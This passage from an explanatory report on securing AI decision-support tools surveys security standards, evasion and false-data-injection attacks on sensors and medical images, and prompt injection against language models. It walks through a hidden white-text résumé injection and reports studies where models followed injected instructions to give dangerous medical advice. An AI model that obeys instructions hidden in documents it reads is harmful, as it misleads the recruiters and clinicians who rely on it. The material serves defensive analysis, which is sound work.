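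The outline uses NIST's attack taxonomy, in which Vassilev and colleagues number each type of attack. The entry for AC-6 refers to NISTAML.011 (model poisoning) and NISTAML.013 (data poisoning). A team can use these numbers to find the controls in the catalogue that apply to each row of its own threat map, such as "past hiring records". If a threat has no matching control, someone needs to find a safeguard elsewhere or accept the risk in writing.

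The 2025 edition of the taxonomy is final, and its use is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, and comments are due by 18 December. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which take actions on their own, and it has a new index for them. The 2025 edition remains the better reference for now for software that only advises, and the overlay outline uses that edition's numbers.

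### Setting priorities and choosing a baseline

A catalogue of controls gives little help in deciding what to do first. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) proposes priorities from 1 (highest) to 3 for the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk. It sets separate priorities for three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first area applies to every decision support system. The second also applies to one important kind, software that ranks security alerts for human analysts.

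Megas and colleagues give priority 1 in securing AI systems to traceable identities for those systems, least privilege and general staff training. They want the training to cover model limitations and adversarial inputs, and they expect it to need frequent updates. They also recommend training security analysts to spot fabricated or manipulated output before acting on it, and suggest treating a high rate of human overrides as a sign that the system needs attention. Both ideas would be as useful to a recruiter or a plant operator as to a security analyst.

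The profile gives incident planning only priority 3 for AI systems. It suggests reducing what the model can reach, finding the cause in the logs, and restoring an earlier model and perhaps an earlier dataset. That priority looks too low for decision support. If a poisoned model has been ranking applicants for a month, restoring the earlier model doesn't help the people who were wrongly rejected, so the company also needs a plan for finding them. The priorities may change, since the profile is a preliminary draft. It was published on 16 December 2025, and Megas and colleagues took comments until 30 January 2026.

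The British government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, is shorter and already final. It is voluntary and has 13 principles covering the life of a system from design to disposal. The European standards body ETSI used it as the basis for a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later for a European Standard, EN 304 223. The ETSI text is probably the best choice for a company that wants to put one published AI security baseline into a supplier contract, because it is final, covers both predictive and language models, and separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). Meeting it doesn't by itself prove compliance with the AI Act, because only standards that the European Commission has cited for that purpose create a legal presumption of conformity.

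The code's fourth principle covers human responsibility. If an organisation uses human oversight to control risk, the code requires technical measures that make the oversight work, so an instruction in the operating manual telling the recruiter to "exercise judgement" would not be enough. The code also recommends designing systems so that people can easily assess the outputs they are responsible for.

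Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives practical examples for four situations: a chatbot, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to a language model, and an openly released language model. The fraud detector is the closest to a predictive model that advises someone. The code often uses the word "regularly" for how often to act, which Sotiropoulos interprets as anything from continuous checks for high risks to annual checks for low risks. He does not explain how to verify that an organisation has met each provision, and leaves that to standards bodies and certifiers. The credibility of a supplier's claim to follow the code therefore depends on the evidence the supplier can show.

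### Stricter expectations for industrial plant

In an industrial plant, a wrong decision can injure people within minutes. CISA and ASD's ACSC published guidance for this setting in December 2025 with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether a particular use in the plant is justified, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. The guidance is not binding, but an operator who ignored it might have to explain why to a regulator or an insurer after an accident.

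The agencies' firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because they are unreliable and, in particular, tend to fabricate plausible answers. The safer reading is that a language model may help an operator find a relief valve's test record, but the operator must then read the record. A narrower reading would restrict only models that make decisions, not those that give advice. However, the agencies also warn of unsafe conditions when decision-makers receive false information. An operator who restarts a boiler because a language model's summary lists the valve as having passed its test has in effect let the model make the safety decision.

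The agencies make several recommendations that are more concrete than anything in the AI Act. They prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, so that the system has no permanent connection into the plant's network. They advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI methods when the system's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. They also recommend that logs identify the AI system separately from ordinary users and machines, so that investigators can tell who or what took an action. Finally, they want suppliers to disclose signs that their product can give improper advice, which goes beyond the usual duty to report software vulnerabilities. This may be the most useful clause for a buyer to copy into a contract, because a supplier usually hears about bad advice first, from its other customers.

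The agencies note that international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial plants, and they name ETSI's TS 104 223 among the leading standards. A plant that adopts TS 104 223 still needs its existing safety engineering, including its protective relays.

### Where the sources agree and what they leave open

The table compares the sources by safeguard. "Named" means NIST lists the control for possible inclusion but has not yet drafted AI-specific advice on it. The AI Act column includes a few articles beyond 14 and 15.

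| Safeguard | EU AI Act (law; high-risk duties apply from December 2027) | NIST overlay outline and Cyber AI Profile (drafts) | CISA and ASD's ACSC (guidance) | UK code and ETSI (voluntary code, published standard) | FDA (guidance on an existing law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Resist unauthorised changes | Draft advice; priority 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Input checks | Measures against inputs built to cause errors | Named | Monitor inputs | Yes | Point out missing or corrupted data |
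| Output checks | Accuracy duty only | Named | Monitor outputs | Test outputs | No |
| Provenance | Record the origin of training data | Named | Ask suppliers for a list of components | Yes | Describe development data |
| Logging | Yes | Named | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human review | Yes | No specific control yet | Yes | Yes | Central condition |
| Training for users | Yes, for overseers | Priority 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
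| Fallback | Suggested as one means of robustness | Named | Yes, with thresholds | Recovery plan | No |
| Testing against attack | Implied by the duty to resist attacks | Draft advice on threat modelling; penetration testing named | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tolerable attack success rate | None | None | None | None | None |

Standards and laws agree most on access control, logging and human review. An organisation that lacks any of these would find it hard to defend its system to a regulator or a customer. Output checks have the weakest support, perhaps because security standards were developed for software whose output was either correct or visibly broken. They deserve more weight in decision support, because most decision-makers see only the system's output.

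None of the sources sets a limit on how often an attack may succeed. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of security, and NIST leaves quality metrics to each organisation. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a risk tolerance because it depends heavily on the application. In the fictional generator project, CISA and ASD's ACSC set targets of 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, but they ask only that false alarms be "rare" and give no figure for attacks. The sources also don't specify how much time reviewers need per case, what share of wrong advice they must catch, or whether the reviewers' evidence must come from somewhere the attacker can't reach.

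Leaving out a numerical limit makes sense because one that suits a résumé ranker would be dangerously lax for a ward alarm, and suppliers would soon use easy tests to meet a single figure. But somebody still has to choose a limit, and if the organisation doesn't, whoever signs off the system will do so without realising it.

The number should refer to decision-level attack success, the share of attacks that end in a wrong human decision, not just wrong advice. Suppose a plant's operator expects ten serious attempts a year and will accept a 1 per cent chance that at least one leads to a harmful decision. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ must be at most 0.01, so p can be at most about 0.001, or one in a thousand. In the hypothetical plant described earlier, 6 per cent of attempts cause harm, which is about 60 times that limit, and this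 could happen even with every safeguard in the table in place.

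## Protecting measurements and records from manipulation

Evasion attacks can target sensor readings in a plant, images and patient records in a hospital, or the claims in a résumé. Their effect on a predictive model's output depends partly on how many inputs the attacker can change and by how much.

### How small changes add up in a score

Suppose the generator model is a logistic regression, like the résumé scorer described earlier, where s is the logarithm of the odds of failure:

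s = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Engineers usually scale the inputs first, so that one unit of each x equals that sensor's standard deviation, a measure of its ordinary spread. If an attacker can move every scaled input by at most e, he lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. The sum s then falls by

e × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

and no other change within the limit moves it further.

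Suppose the model has 200 inputs, each with a weight of 0.04 or −0.04, and e is 0.1, a tenth of the ordinary spread. The absolute weights sum to 8, so the attacker can shift s by 8 × 0.1 = 0.8. The model gives a warning when the failure score reaches 0.70, which corresponds to an s of 0.85. The attack lowers s from 1.59 to 0.79 and the score from 0.83 to 0.69, so the warning disappears.

Random sensor errors of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift s by only 0.06. The attacker can shift it about 14 times as far because he chooses the direction of every change. With equal weights, this advantage is the square root of the number of inputs, or 224 for a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels. A model that remains accurate despite sensor noise may therefore still be easy to fool.

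Splitting the sensors among separately protected networks limits the damage from any one break-in, whatever the model's weights are. By the same formula, an intruder who can write to only 20 of the 200 inputs can shift s by 0.08, which leaves the warning in place.

### Deep models and medical images

Close to any one case, a deep neural network's output changes roughly like a weighted sum of its inputs. The weights are the network's gradient at that point, so they vary from case to case. The attacker calculates the gradient, moves every input a small step in the harmful direction, and repeats the process, keeping the total change to each input below a limit, e. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) traces this explanation to Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed the weakness to near-linear behaviour in models with very many inputs.

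The simple formula no longer gives an exact limit for such a model. Testers must search for the worst change, and a failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists. An attacker without a copy of the model can't calculate its gradient, but can build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one, or query the real model repeatedly and keep the changes that work. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes attacks on a model's stated uncertainty as well as its prediction, so a high confidence score doesn't prove that the data is unaltered.

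Finlayson and colleagues brought the problem to medicine's attention in the late 2010s by showing that accurate medical image classifiers could fail after changes that people couldn't see. They tested attacks both with and without access to the model, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025). Ma and colleagues later found that it takes smaller changes to fool a classifier of medical images than one of everyday photographs. They also found the altered medical images easier to detect, according to *LatAtk*, a paper on attacks aimed at the diseased part of an image.

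In later work, Curl and colleagues attacked seven image models in 3,500 combinations of model, dataset, attack method and attack strength. Most methods succeeded about 81 per cent of the time when the attack was built on one model and tried on another, and an attack built on several models at once succeeded 92 per cent of the time. But the models had been trained on everyday photographs and not retrained for the medical tasks. They would mislabel many of the images even without an attack, so we can learn little from the experiment about a working diagnostic system.

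Outside the laboratory, an attacker must get the altered image to the model. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes ways to do this with tissue slides. An intruder could alter the image files in the scanner, the hospital archive or a web portal for second opinions. Someone could also tamper with the glass coverslips before scanning. Altering the files requires the kind of access that ordinary hospital intruders sometimes get. Tampering with the coverslips requires a person in the supply chain and a pattern that still works once the scanner has captured it.

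An intruder with write access to the image archive could swap one patient's scan for another's. An invisible change to the scan would be harder to detect, because a radiologist who opens the image sees nothing wrong with it. The radiologist's own reading is still good evidence, though, because the change affects the model's output without visibly altering the image.

### False readings that agree with one another

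Plants and power grids have long had a defence against bad sensors, which is to measure more than they strictly need and check that the readings are consistent. Grid operators do this through state estimation. The meter readings z depend on the unknown state of the grid x (mainly voltage angles at different points) roughly as

z = Hx + error

where the matrix H describes how the grid is connected. Software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, then calculates the residual ‖z − Hx̂‖, the overall distance between the readings and what the estimate implies they should be. It raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold.

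Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to defeat this check. An attacker who adds a = Hc to the readings, for any c, shifts the estimate from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is ‖z + Hc − H(x̂ + c)‖. The Hc terms cancel, so it equals the old residual, and the altered readings pass the check whenever the original readings would have.

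For example, suppose three equally accurate meters measure the pressure in one pipe. The true pressure is 10, H is a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average of the readings. Each meter has a typical error of 1, and the alarm threshold is 3, which would give a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time. For simplicity, the meters that have not been tampered with read exactly 10 in the cases below.

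| Meters falsified | Readings | Estimate | Residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 | No |
| One | 10, 10, 16 | 12 | 4.9 | Yes |
| One | 10, 10, 13.6 | 11.2 | 2.9 | No |
| Two | 10, 13.6, 13.6 | 12.4 | 2.9 | No |
| Two | 10, 16, 16 | 14 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Three | 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 0 | No |

Pressure readings of 10, 10, 16 and of 12, 12, 12 both average to 12, the same wrong estimate, but the check catches only the first set because its readings disagree. An attacker who controls all three meters can report any pressure, so redundancy helps only if at least one meter is out of his reach. Even with only one or two meters, he can distort the estimate by keeping the false readings within the error that the check tolerates.

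An alarm can also lead to a worse estimate. A traditional response is to discard the reading that fits worst and estimate again. With readings of 10, 16 and 16, the software would discard the 10, which came from the meter that was not tampered with, and settle on 16 with a residual of zero. Liu and colleagues note that engineers developed better methods for errors that depend on one another, but those methods begin with the same residual check, so a perfectly consistent attack never triggers them.

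An attacker may be able to corrupt a large power grid's data by falsifying only a few meters. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues needed to falsify only 10 meters in most cases to introduce a chosen error in one quantity. Few meters depend on any one quantity, so the rest offer little protection. The attacker would need to know the grid's current layout, which changes with daily maintenance, and to reach meters in guarded substations. The simulations used a simplified linear model and left out the operators, who might have noticed something odd.

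A newer attack doesn't require knowing the grid's layout. In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model to learn how a grid's readings vary together, using only past data from the sensors the attacker controls. They tested it on a simulated 300-point grid with a year of real hourly demand from PJM, an American grid operator. Sensors covered 87 of the points, and the attacker could alter readings at 9, 26, 52 or all 87 of those points.

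Averaged over these four cases, the attack evaded ten machine-learning detectors 84 per cent of the time and the standard residual check 83 per cent of the time. An attacker who controlled only nine sensors still evaded the machine-learning detectors 82 per cent of the time. These detectors had been trained on data that included examples of this attack. The false readings misplaced an average of 22 per cent of the load. For example, if two towns each use 50 megawatts but are estimated to use 61 and 39, the total is right but 22 per cent of the load is misplaced.

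This is a laboratory result. A real intruder would first have to collect or steal a long history of readings, then control several substations' data feeds at once. Islam and colleagues also measured errors in the estimate, not grid operators' decisions. Still, a grid company shouldn't rely mainly on keeping its layout secret.

### Authenticating the source

The first safeguard is to verify the source of each reading. The sensor computes a short code from the reading, the time and a secret key, and sends it with the reading. The receiving software checks the code and rejects any reading that someone has changed in transit. Including the time stops an intruder from replaying last month's healthy vibration signal. A hospital scanner can sign its images in a similar way.

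NIST's overlay outline lists two relevant controls for possible inclusion. SI-7 covers the integrity of software and information, and SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. A plant can apply both to its sensors, but an employer can't restrict résumés to trusted sources.

Many older sensors can't compute such codes. A small gateway beside each sensor can do it instead, but the cable between the two stays exposed. Someone also has to manage the keys, because an expired key can cut off genuine data just as an attacker could. In hospitals, compressing or converting an image changes its data and breaks the signature, so the archive has to check the original before signing the new version.

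Authentication proves where a reading came from, but not that it is true. It doesn't help if an intruder controls the sensor, or if someone cools a temperature probe with a wet cloth. Similarly, an image of a tampered coverslip would still have a valid signature.

### Range and plausibility checks

Range checks, which reject impossible values, cost almost nothing, and every system should have them, but they stop only careless attackers.

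*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measures how often altered sensor data can mislead a predictive model despite a range check. The tests used NASA's simulated data on aircraft engines and a model that predicts, from 30 cycles of sensor data, how many cycles an engine has left. The full system also includes a language model that issues work orders, but these tests concern only the sensors. The attacker could alter sensor data but not the model or the check. With a fixed range as the only check, an attacker who knew its limits could make a healthy engine appear to need urgent maintenance in 53 per cent of cases, and a failing engine appear safe in 15 per cent.

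They then checked each prediction against the engine's own history. Without a repair, remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. If recent predictions gave an engine 80 cycles, it should have about 70 ten cycles later, so a prediction of 30 or 110 is suspicious. This check cut the two figures to 4.6 per cent and zero, but wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of clean cases. All these figures assume an idealised attacker who can move the prediction by up to 65 cycles in either direction, so they are upper limits for a single false reading.

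The same approach worked less well on real data from an air-supply unit on the Porto metro. An attacker could still hide 18 per cent of failing cases, down from 50 per cent, and the check wrongly flagged 7.5 per cent of clean cases. The data covered only two failures, too few to set the check's threshold reliably.

An attacker can defeat the history check by lowering the prediction a little at a time. The check accepts each false value into the history, which makes the next one look normal. This could cause false alarms in up to 64 per cent of healthy cases, and as few as four steps might be enough. An attacker can also trigger the check on purpose. Arunkumar and colleagues built an attack that sent 96 per cent of cases to a human planner, who would soon be overwhelmed.

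Physical checks built into a learned detector have a similar limit. In the grid experiment, Islam and colleagues found that crude random changes escaped an ordinary detector 90 per cent of the time, but only 5 per cent once the detector also tested whether readings obeyed the equations of power flow. Their own attack still escaped the best such detector 74 per cent of the time. These checks are worth having because they raise the skill an attacker needs, but data that pass them may still be false.

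Images can't be checked against a comparable physical law, so defenders try to remove or detect the alterations. In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, simple processing of the image before it reached the model recovered up to 36 per cent of the accuracy lost to attacks on the pixels, with negligible loss of accuracy on clean images. The processing brought no statistically significant recovery against an attack on the image's frequencies.

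*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a radiology detector and claims that no attack can be adapted to evade it. Buyers should be sceptical of such claims until outsiders have tried to evade the detector. Arunkumar and colleagues tested a statistical detector that caught every case of a fixed attack on engine data, but an attacker who knew its threshold evaded it and caused a false alarm in half of the healthy cases.

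### One measurement the attacker can't reach

An attacker inside the network cannot make all three pressure meters agree on a false value if one of them has its own cable and display outside that network. The operator should compare the estimate with this protected meter directly instead of letting the software average it with the others. If the protected meter reads 10 and the other two read 13.6, the average of 12.4 raises no alarm, but an operator who trusts the protected meter sees that the estimate differs from it by 2.4.

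One protected meter is enough for the pipe because there is only one unknown. In general, a hidden attack a = Hc must leave every protected meter unchanged. To rule out all such attacks, the protected meters must determine the whole state on their own, which takes at least as many meters as there are unknowns. The test grid has about 300 unknowns, so it needs at least that many protected meters. A grid company that can't afford this should first protect the meters used for its most dangerous decisions.

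The protected measurement also has to be recent. Arunkumar and colleagues tried resetting their engine check at regular inspections, so that the attacker couldn't shift its reference in between. Resetting every 25 cycles reduced the slow attack's false alarms from 64 to 48 per cent of healthy cases. Resetting every 50 cycles resulted in false alarms for 66 per cent, slightly worse than with no inspections, because the old reference no longer matched the engine.

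For the generator, a technician can take this measurement with the handheld vibration meter mentioned earlier, though this takes time. In a hospital, a nurse can ask the patient about a penicillin allergy before the first dose. Both checks fail if staff copy the expected answer from the screen. If staff do the checks only when the system raises a warning, an attacker can prevent them by hiding the warning.

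### Adversarial training

Developers can also make the model itself more resistant to manipulated inputs. In adversarial training, a program searches at each training step for the small changes to the training cases that most increase the model's error, then adjusts the model to give the right answer on the altered cases. If each search takes ten steps, training takes roughly ten times as much computing.

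Retraining a model to resist attacks usually makes it somewhat less accurate on unmanipulated data. On the engine data, Arunkumar and colleagues saw the model's typical error rise from 13.5 to 14.1 cycles. The share of healthy cases that a fixed attack turned into false alarms fell from 70 to 4 per cent. But when they designed a new attack with full access to the retrained model, it turned 49 per cent of healthy cases into false alarms.

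Medical results are similarly mixed. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reports that robustness improved as the share of altered images in training rose. A review of cancer imaging, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, concludes that adversarial training rarely restores a model's original performance under attack. Adversarial training is a reasonable second safeguard for an image model that outsiders can reach. A buyer should ask whether the supplier's testers designed new attacks against the retrained model, because resistance to old attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

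### Certified robustness

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer for a particular case. For a linear score, the formula at the start of this section provides one. The attacker in that example can shift s by at most 0.8 in either direction, so he can push a score across the 0.70 threshold only if it lies between about 0.51 and 0.84. He could therefore suppress the warning at 0.83 but not one at 0.90. The plant could require an independent measurement for every score in that band.

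Deep models need more work. One method, interval analysis, passes the full range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer, but the calculated range tends to grow so wide that it proves nothing. Another, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many copies of the case with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability at least p (more than one half), and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

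R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. The generator attack moves 200 inputs by 0.1 each, a change of size 1.41, which is well beyond what the certificate covers. Covering it at the same p would take noise with a standard deviation of about 0.61 on every input, which could hide the early signs of a worn bearing. The software also has to run the model hundreds or thousands of times per case. Because it estimates p from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

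A valid certificate covers only small changes to a model's input. It doesn't apply when an intruder replaces a whole signal or swaps two patients' scans, and it doesn't prove that the model's original answer was right. Certificates are therefore most useful where an attacker has to keep changes small to avoid notice. Most plants would probably do better to spend the money on a separate meter.

### Honest adaptation and falsification

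People who know that software will score them change what they submit, and much of this is legitimate. An applicant who learns that the résumé model rewards a welding certificate might take the course and earn it. Another might already hold the certificate and move it to the first page. A third might claim one he doesn't have. The model sees the same input in all three cases, but only the third applicant has falsified anything. (Hidden text written to instruct a language model is a different kind of attack, with its own safeguards.)

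Research on evasion often ignores this difference. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025) treats the problem as a game in which the developer chooses a model and adversaries then alter their data to get the prediction they want. The developer trains the model on the pessimistic assumption that when several responses suit the adversaries equally well, they will pick the one that hurts the model most. This assumption is sensible against fraud, but in hiring it could lead the model to give less weight to welding certificates because some applicants lie about them, which would put honest welders at a disadvantage.

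Checking certificates with the issuing bodies is fairer. The employer can do this for everyone on the interview list and a random sample of the rest. It should not reject people just because their résumés look tailored to the software, since careful applicants and those who paid for advice will look the same as cheats.

Sometimes a true claim raises an applicant's score without making them better at the job. If a one-day online course adds as much to the score as two years of practice, applicants will take the course. They have done nothing wrong, and the employer should change the weight given to the course or set a practical welding test.

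## Protecting language model advice from hidden instructions

An applicant to the résumé company can try to control the three-line summary the recruiter sees by writing instructions to the language model in his résumé. This is called prompt injection, and no known safeguard prevents it completely. The best models of 2026 resist it far better than those of a year earlier. But most published tests measure whether an attacker can make a model take a harmful action, such as sending out private data. There is much less evidence on whether an attacker can slant what a model tells a decision-maker.

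### Why instructions and documents get mixed up

Databases once had a similar-looking problem called SQL injection, in which someone would type database commands into a web form and the database would run them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the form's contents separately, so the database never runs the contents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why language models have no equivalent remedy.

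A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose I is the employer's instructions, D is the résumé, and the summary y has m tokens. The model gives the summary the probability

P(y | I, D) = P(y₁ | I, D) × P(y₂ | I, D, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | I, D, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

I and D appear together in every factor, and nothing in the calculation ensures that the model treats only I as commands. Developers can train a model to give more weight to I, which makes it less likely to follow commands in D but does not prevent it from doing so. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection and advises organisations to reduce its likelihood and its impact.

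A language model's vulnerability to hidden instructions is closely tied to its ability to follow instructions, which is also what makes it useful. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, gave several models malicious instructions along with real patient notes. Vicuna-13B, a general model, recommended dangerous drug combinations in 2.5 per cent of cases before the attack and 87 per cent after it. PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model of the same size, started at the same rate but reached only 11 per cent. The researchers found that this was because it was poor at following instructions of any kind, not because it was better protected.

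In the résumé company, an attack could go like this:

1. An applicant adds a sentence in white type on a white background. It poses as a note from the personnel department and tells the model to present him as an excellent match.
2. The upload program extracts the text from the file and discards the colours, so the hidden sentence now looks like any other.
3. The software joins the employer's instructions and the résumé into one input.
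4. The model writes a summary that praises the applicant and omits a two-year gap in his employment.
5. The recruiter reads a fluent summary, sees no reason to doubt it, and invites him to an interview.

### Hidden text in research papers and résumés

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers, not yet peer reviewed, that contained hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. The instructions were in white or tiny type, and the papers' lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. One co-author defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI. Finding these instructions doesn't prove that any of them changed a reviewer's verdict.

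Hidden text seems to be more common in résumés. ManpowerGroup, a large staffing company, told The New York Times in October 2025 that it detects hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly a tenth of those it scans with AI. Some of this text may be extra keywords, an older trick for fooling simple search software, so the number of prompt injections is probably lower. Any large employer can still expect to receive a few.

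### How far an injection can move medical advice

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on prompt injection in advice, published in JAMA Network Open as *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They wrote 12 scenarios, each with an unsafe or unsuitable recommendation for the attack to produce, such as an opioid for a tension headache. They ran each scenario three times with an injection and three times without on each of three small commercial models, for a total of 216 simulated conversations.

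Each conversation had six turns. The injection came with the patient's request for treatment on the third turn, and the researchers checked the recommendation on the fourth turn and the follow-up advice on the sixth. Some injections used details of the patient's case to make a doubtful remedy seem suitable. Injections for the most dangerous drugs included invented guidelines or research summaries.

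The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations, while no more than 4 of the 108 conversations without an injection produced the bad recommendation. It worked every time on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and 30 times out of 36 on Claude 3 Haiku, which refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

The bad recommendation was still present on the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations. The attack probably did not cause all of these, because in the opioid scenarios 10 of 36 conversations without an injection also ended with the bad advice, compared with 18 of 36 attacked conversations.

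In October 2025, the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three of the leading models of the time. With the injection, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. None recommended it without the injection. Five runs are very few. A model that recommended the drug only 55 per cent of the time would still do so in all five runs about one time in 20. Developers have since replaced all six models in the study.

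The study also assumed an unusually powerful attacker. In the test of the leading models, malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, added instructions to the patient's own message. An attacker with that much access could instead rewrite the reply on the screen, which no improvement to the model would prevent. The main experiment also put the injection in the user's message, which a model is supposed to follow. The results therefore don't show how often an instruction hidden in a referral letter would succeed. No clinicians took part, so the study measured wrong advice but not whether it would lead to wrong decisions.

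Yang and colleagues also assumed a strong attacker, who wrote the instructions that came with each patient note. Their results are most useful for showing how subtle the damage can be. The attack cut GPT-4o's vaccination recommendations from 88 per cent of cases to 6 per cent, which a doctor might well notice. It also raised MRI recommendations from 30 per cent to 94 per cent, but a doctor has less reason to question any single one because an unnecessary scan looks like caution.

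### Removing, marking and detecting injected text

The simplest safeguard is to remove text that a human reader wouldn't see. The software can turn each page into an image, read the text back from the image, and give only that text to the model. If the file contains much more text than the image, some of the text is hidden. The software should also discard comments, document properties and invisible characters. Templates and accessibility labels can add hidden text too, so showing the recruiter what was hidden is fairer than rejecting the applicant automatically.

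Screening for hidden text doesn't help if the instruction is visible. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests web-browsing software against attacks whose visible wording conceals their purpose. A recruiter would probably notice an odd sentence in a one-page résumé, but people might miss a sentence about how to "classify" the findings on page 40 of a contractor's inspection report, and the model would still process it.

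Developers can also mark which parts of the input come from outsiders and tell the model not to follow instructions in those parts. A related method repeats the user's request at the end of the input, after the document. Both require almost no extra resources, and David C considers marking worthwhile because it makes an attack harder.

An injection classifier is a separate program that checks incoming text for instructions. Suppose 20 of the company's 2,000 résumés contain an injection, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the rest. It will flag 18 attackers and about 40 honest applicants. Since most of the flagged applicants are honest, the classifier is a poor basis for rejection, but it is useful for deciding which files a person has to read. Reading all 58 takes less than six hours at six minutes each.

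Lists of forbidden phrases are much weaker than classifiers, because an attacker can reword an instruction in many ways. But even good classifiers have difficulty detecting text meant to slant a model's advice. An instruction to forward somebody's email looks out of place in a résumé, but a claim to meet every job requirement could be an instruction to the model or ordinary boasting.

### Training models to resist

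Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in documents. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model built to attack other models. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI trained it together with a group of defending models. The attacker was rewarded for each successful injection, and the defenders for resisting while still completing their task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods.

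The Hacker News also reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, which trained against this attacker, failed a test of direct injection, where the attacker is the user, six times less often than GPT-5.5. For decision support, the more relevant threat is usually indirect injection, where the attacker writes a document that the model reads. On an indirect test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, only slightly less often than the 20.8 per cent against GPT-5.5. Both figures come from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, in its July 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 5.

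A buyer should therefore ask what kind of attacker a supplier's figure is based on. For example, SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives success rates from 8 to 88 per cent across 15 models, but the attacks appear to come from hostile users in conversation, and a recruiter has little reason to attack her own assistant.

### What happens when attackers adapt

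Most of these defences did well when their inventors tested them against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 of them against attackers who adapted to each defence. An automated attacker proposed injections, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to write the next batch. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

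Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time, although most had failure rates near zero in their original tests. Marking the text and repeating the user's request had let through as few as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks, but the automated attacker beat both more than 95 per cent of the time. Some of the 12 were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content, a different problem, but their testing had the same weakness.

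Other researchers found that adapting the attack made a smaller but still serious difference. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average success rate against defences on one small open model rose from 21.7 to 41.8 per cent when the attacker adapted. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to half the time against the defences that did best against fixed attacks, which included a classifier, a specially trained model, and a method that runs the task a second time without the user's request. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues in which eight defences against indirect injection each failed more than 50 per cent of the time.

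Adaptive attackers need feedback, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave theirs plenty, along with a great deal of computing power. An ordinary applicant gets almost no feedback, but a coaching firm with an account at the same software supplier could test hundreds of versions of an injection and sell the best one. The company should assume that injections it receives may already have worked on the same software elsewhere.

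### Where the models of 2026 stand

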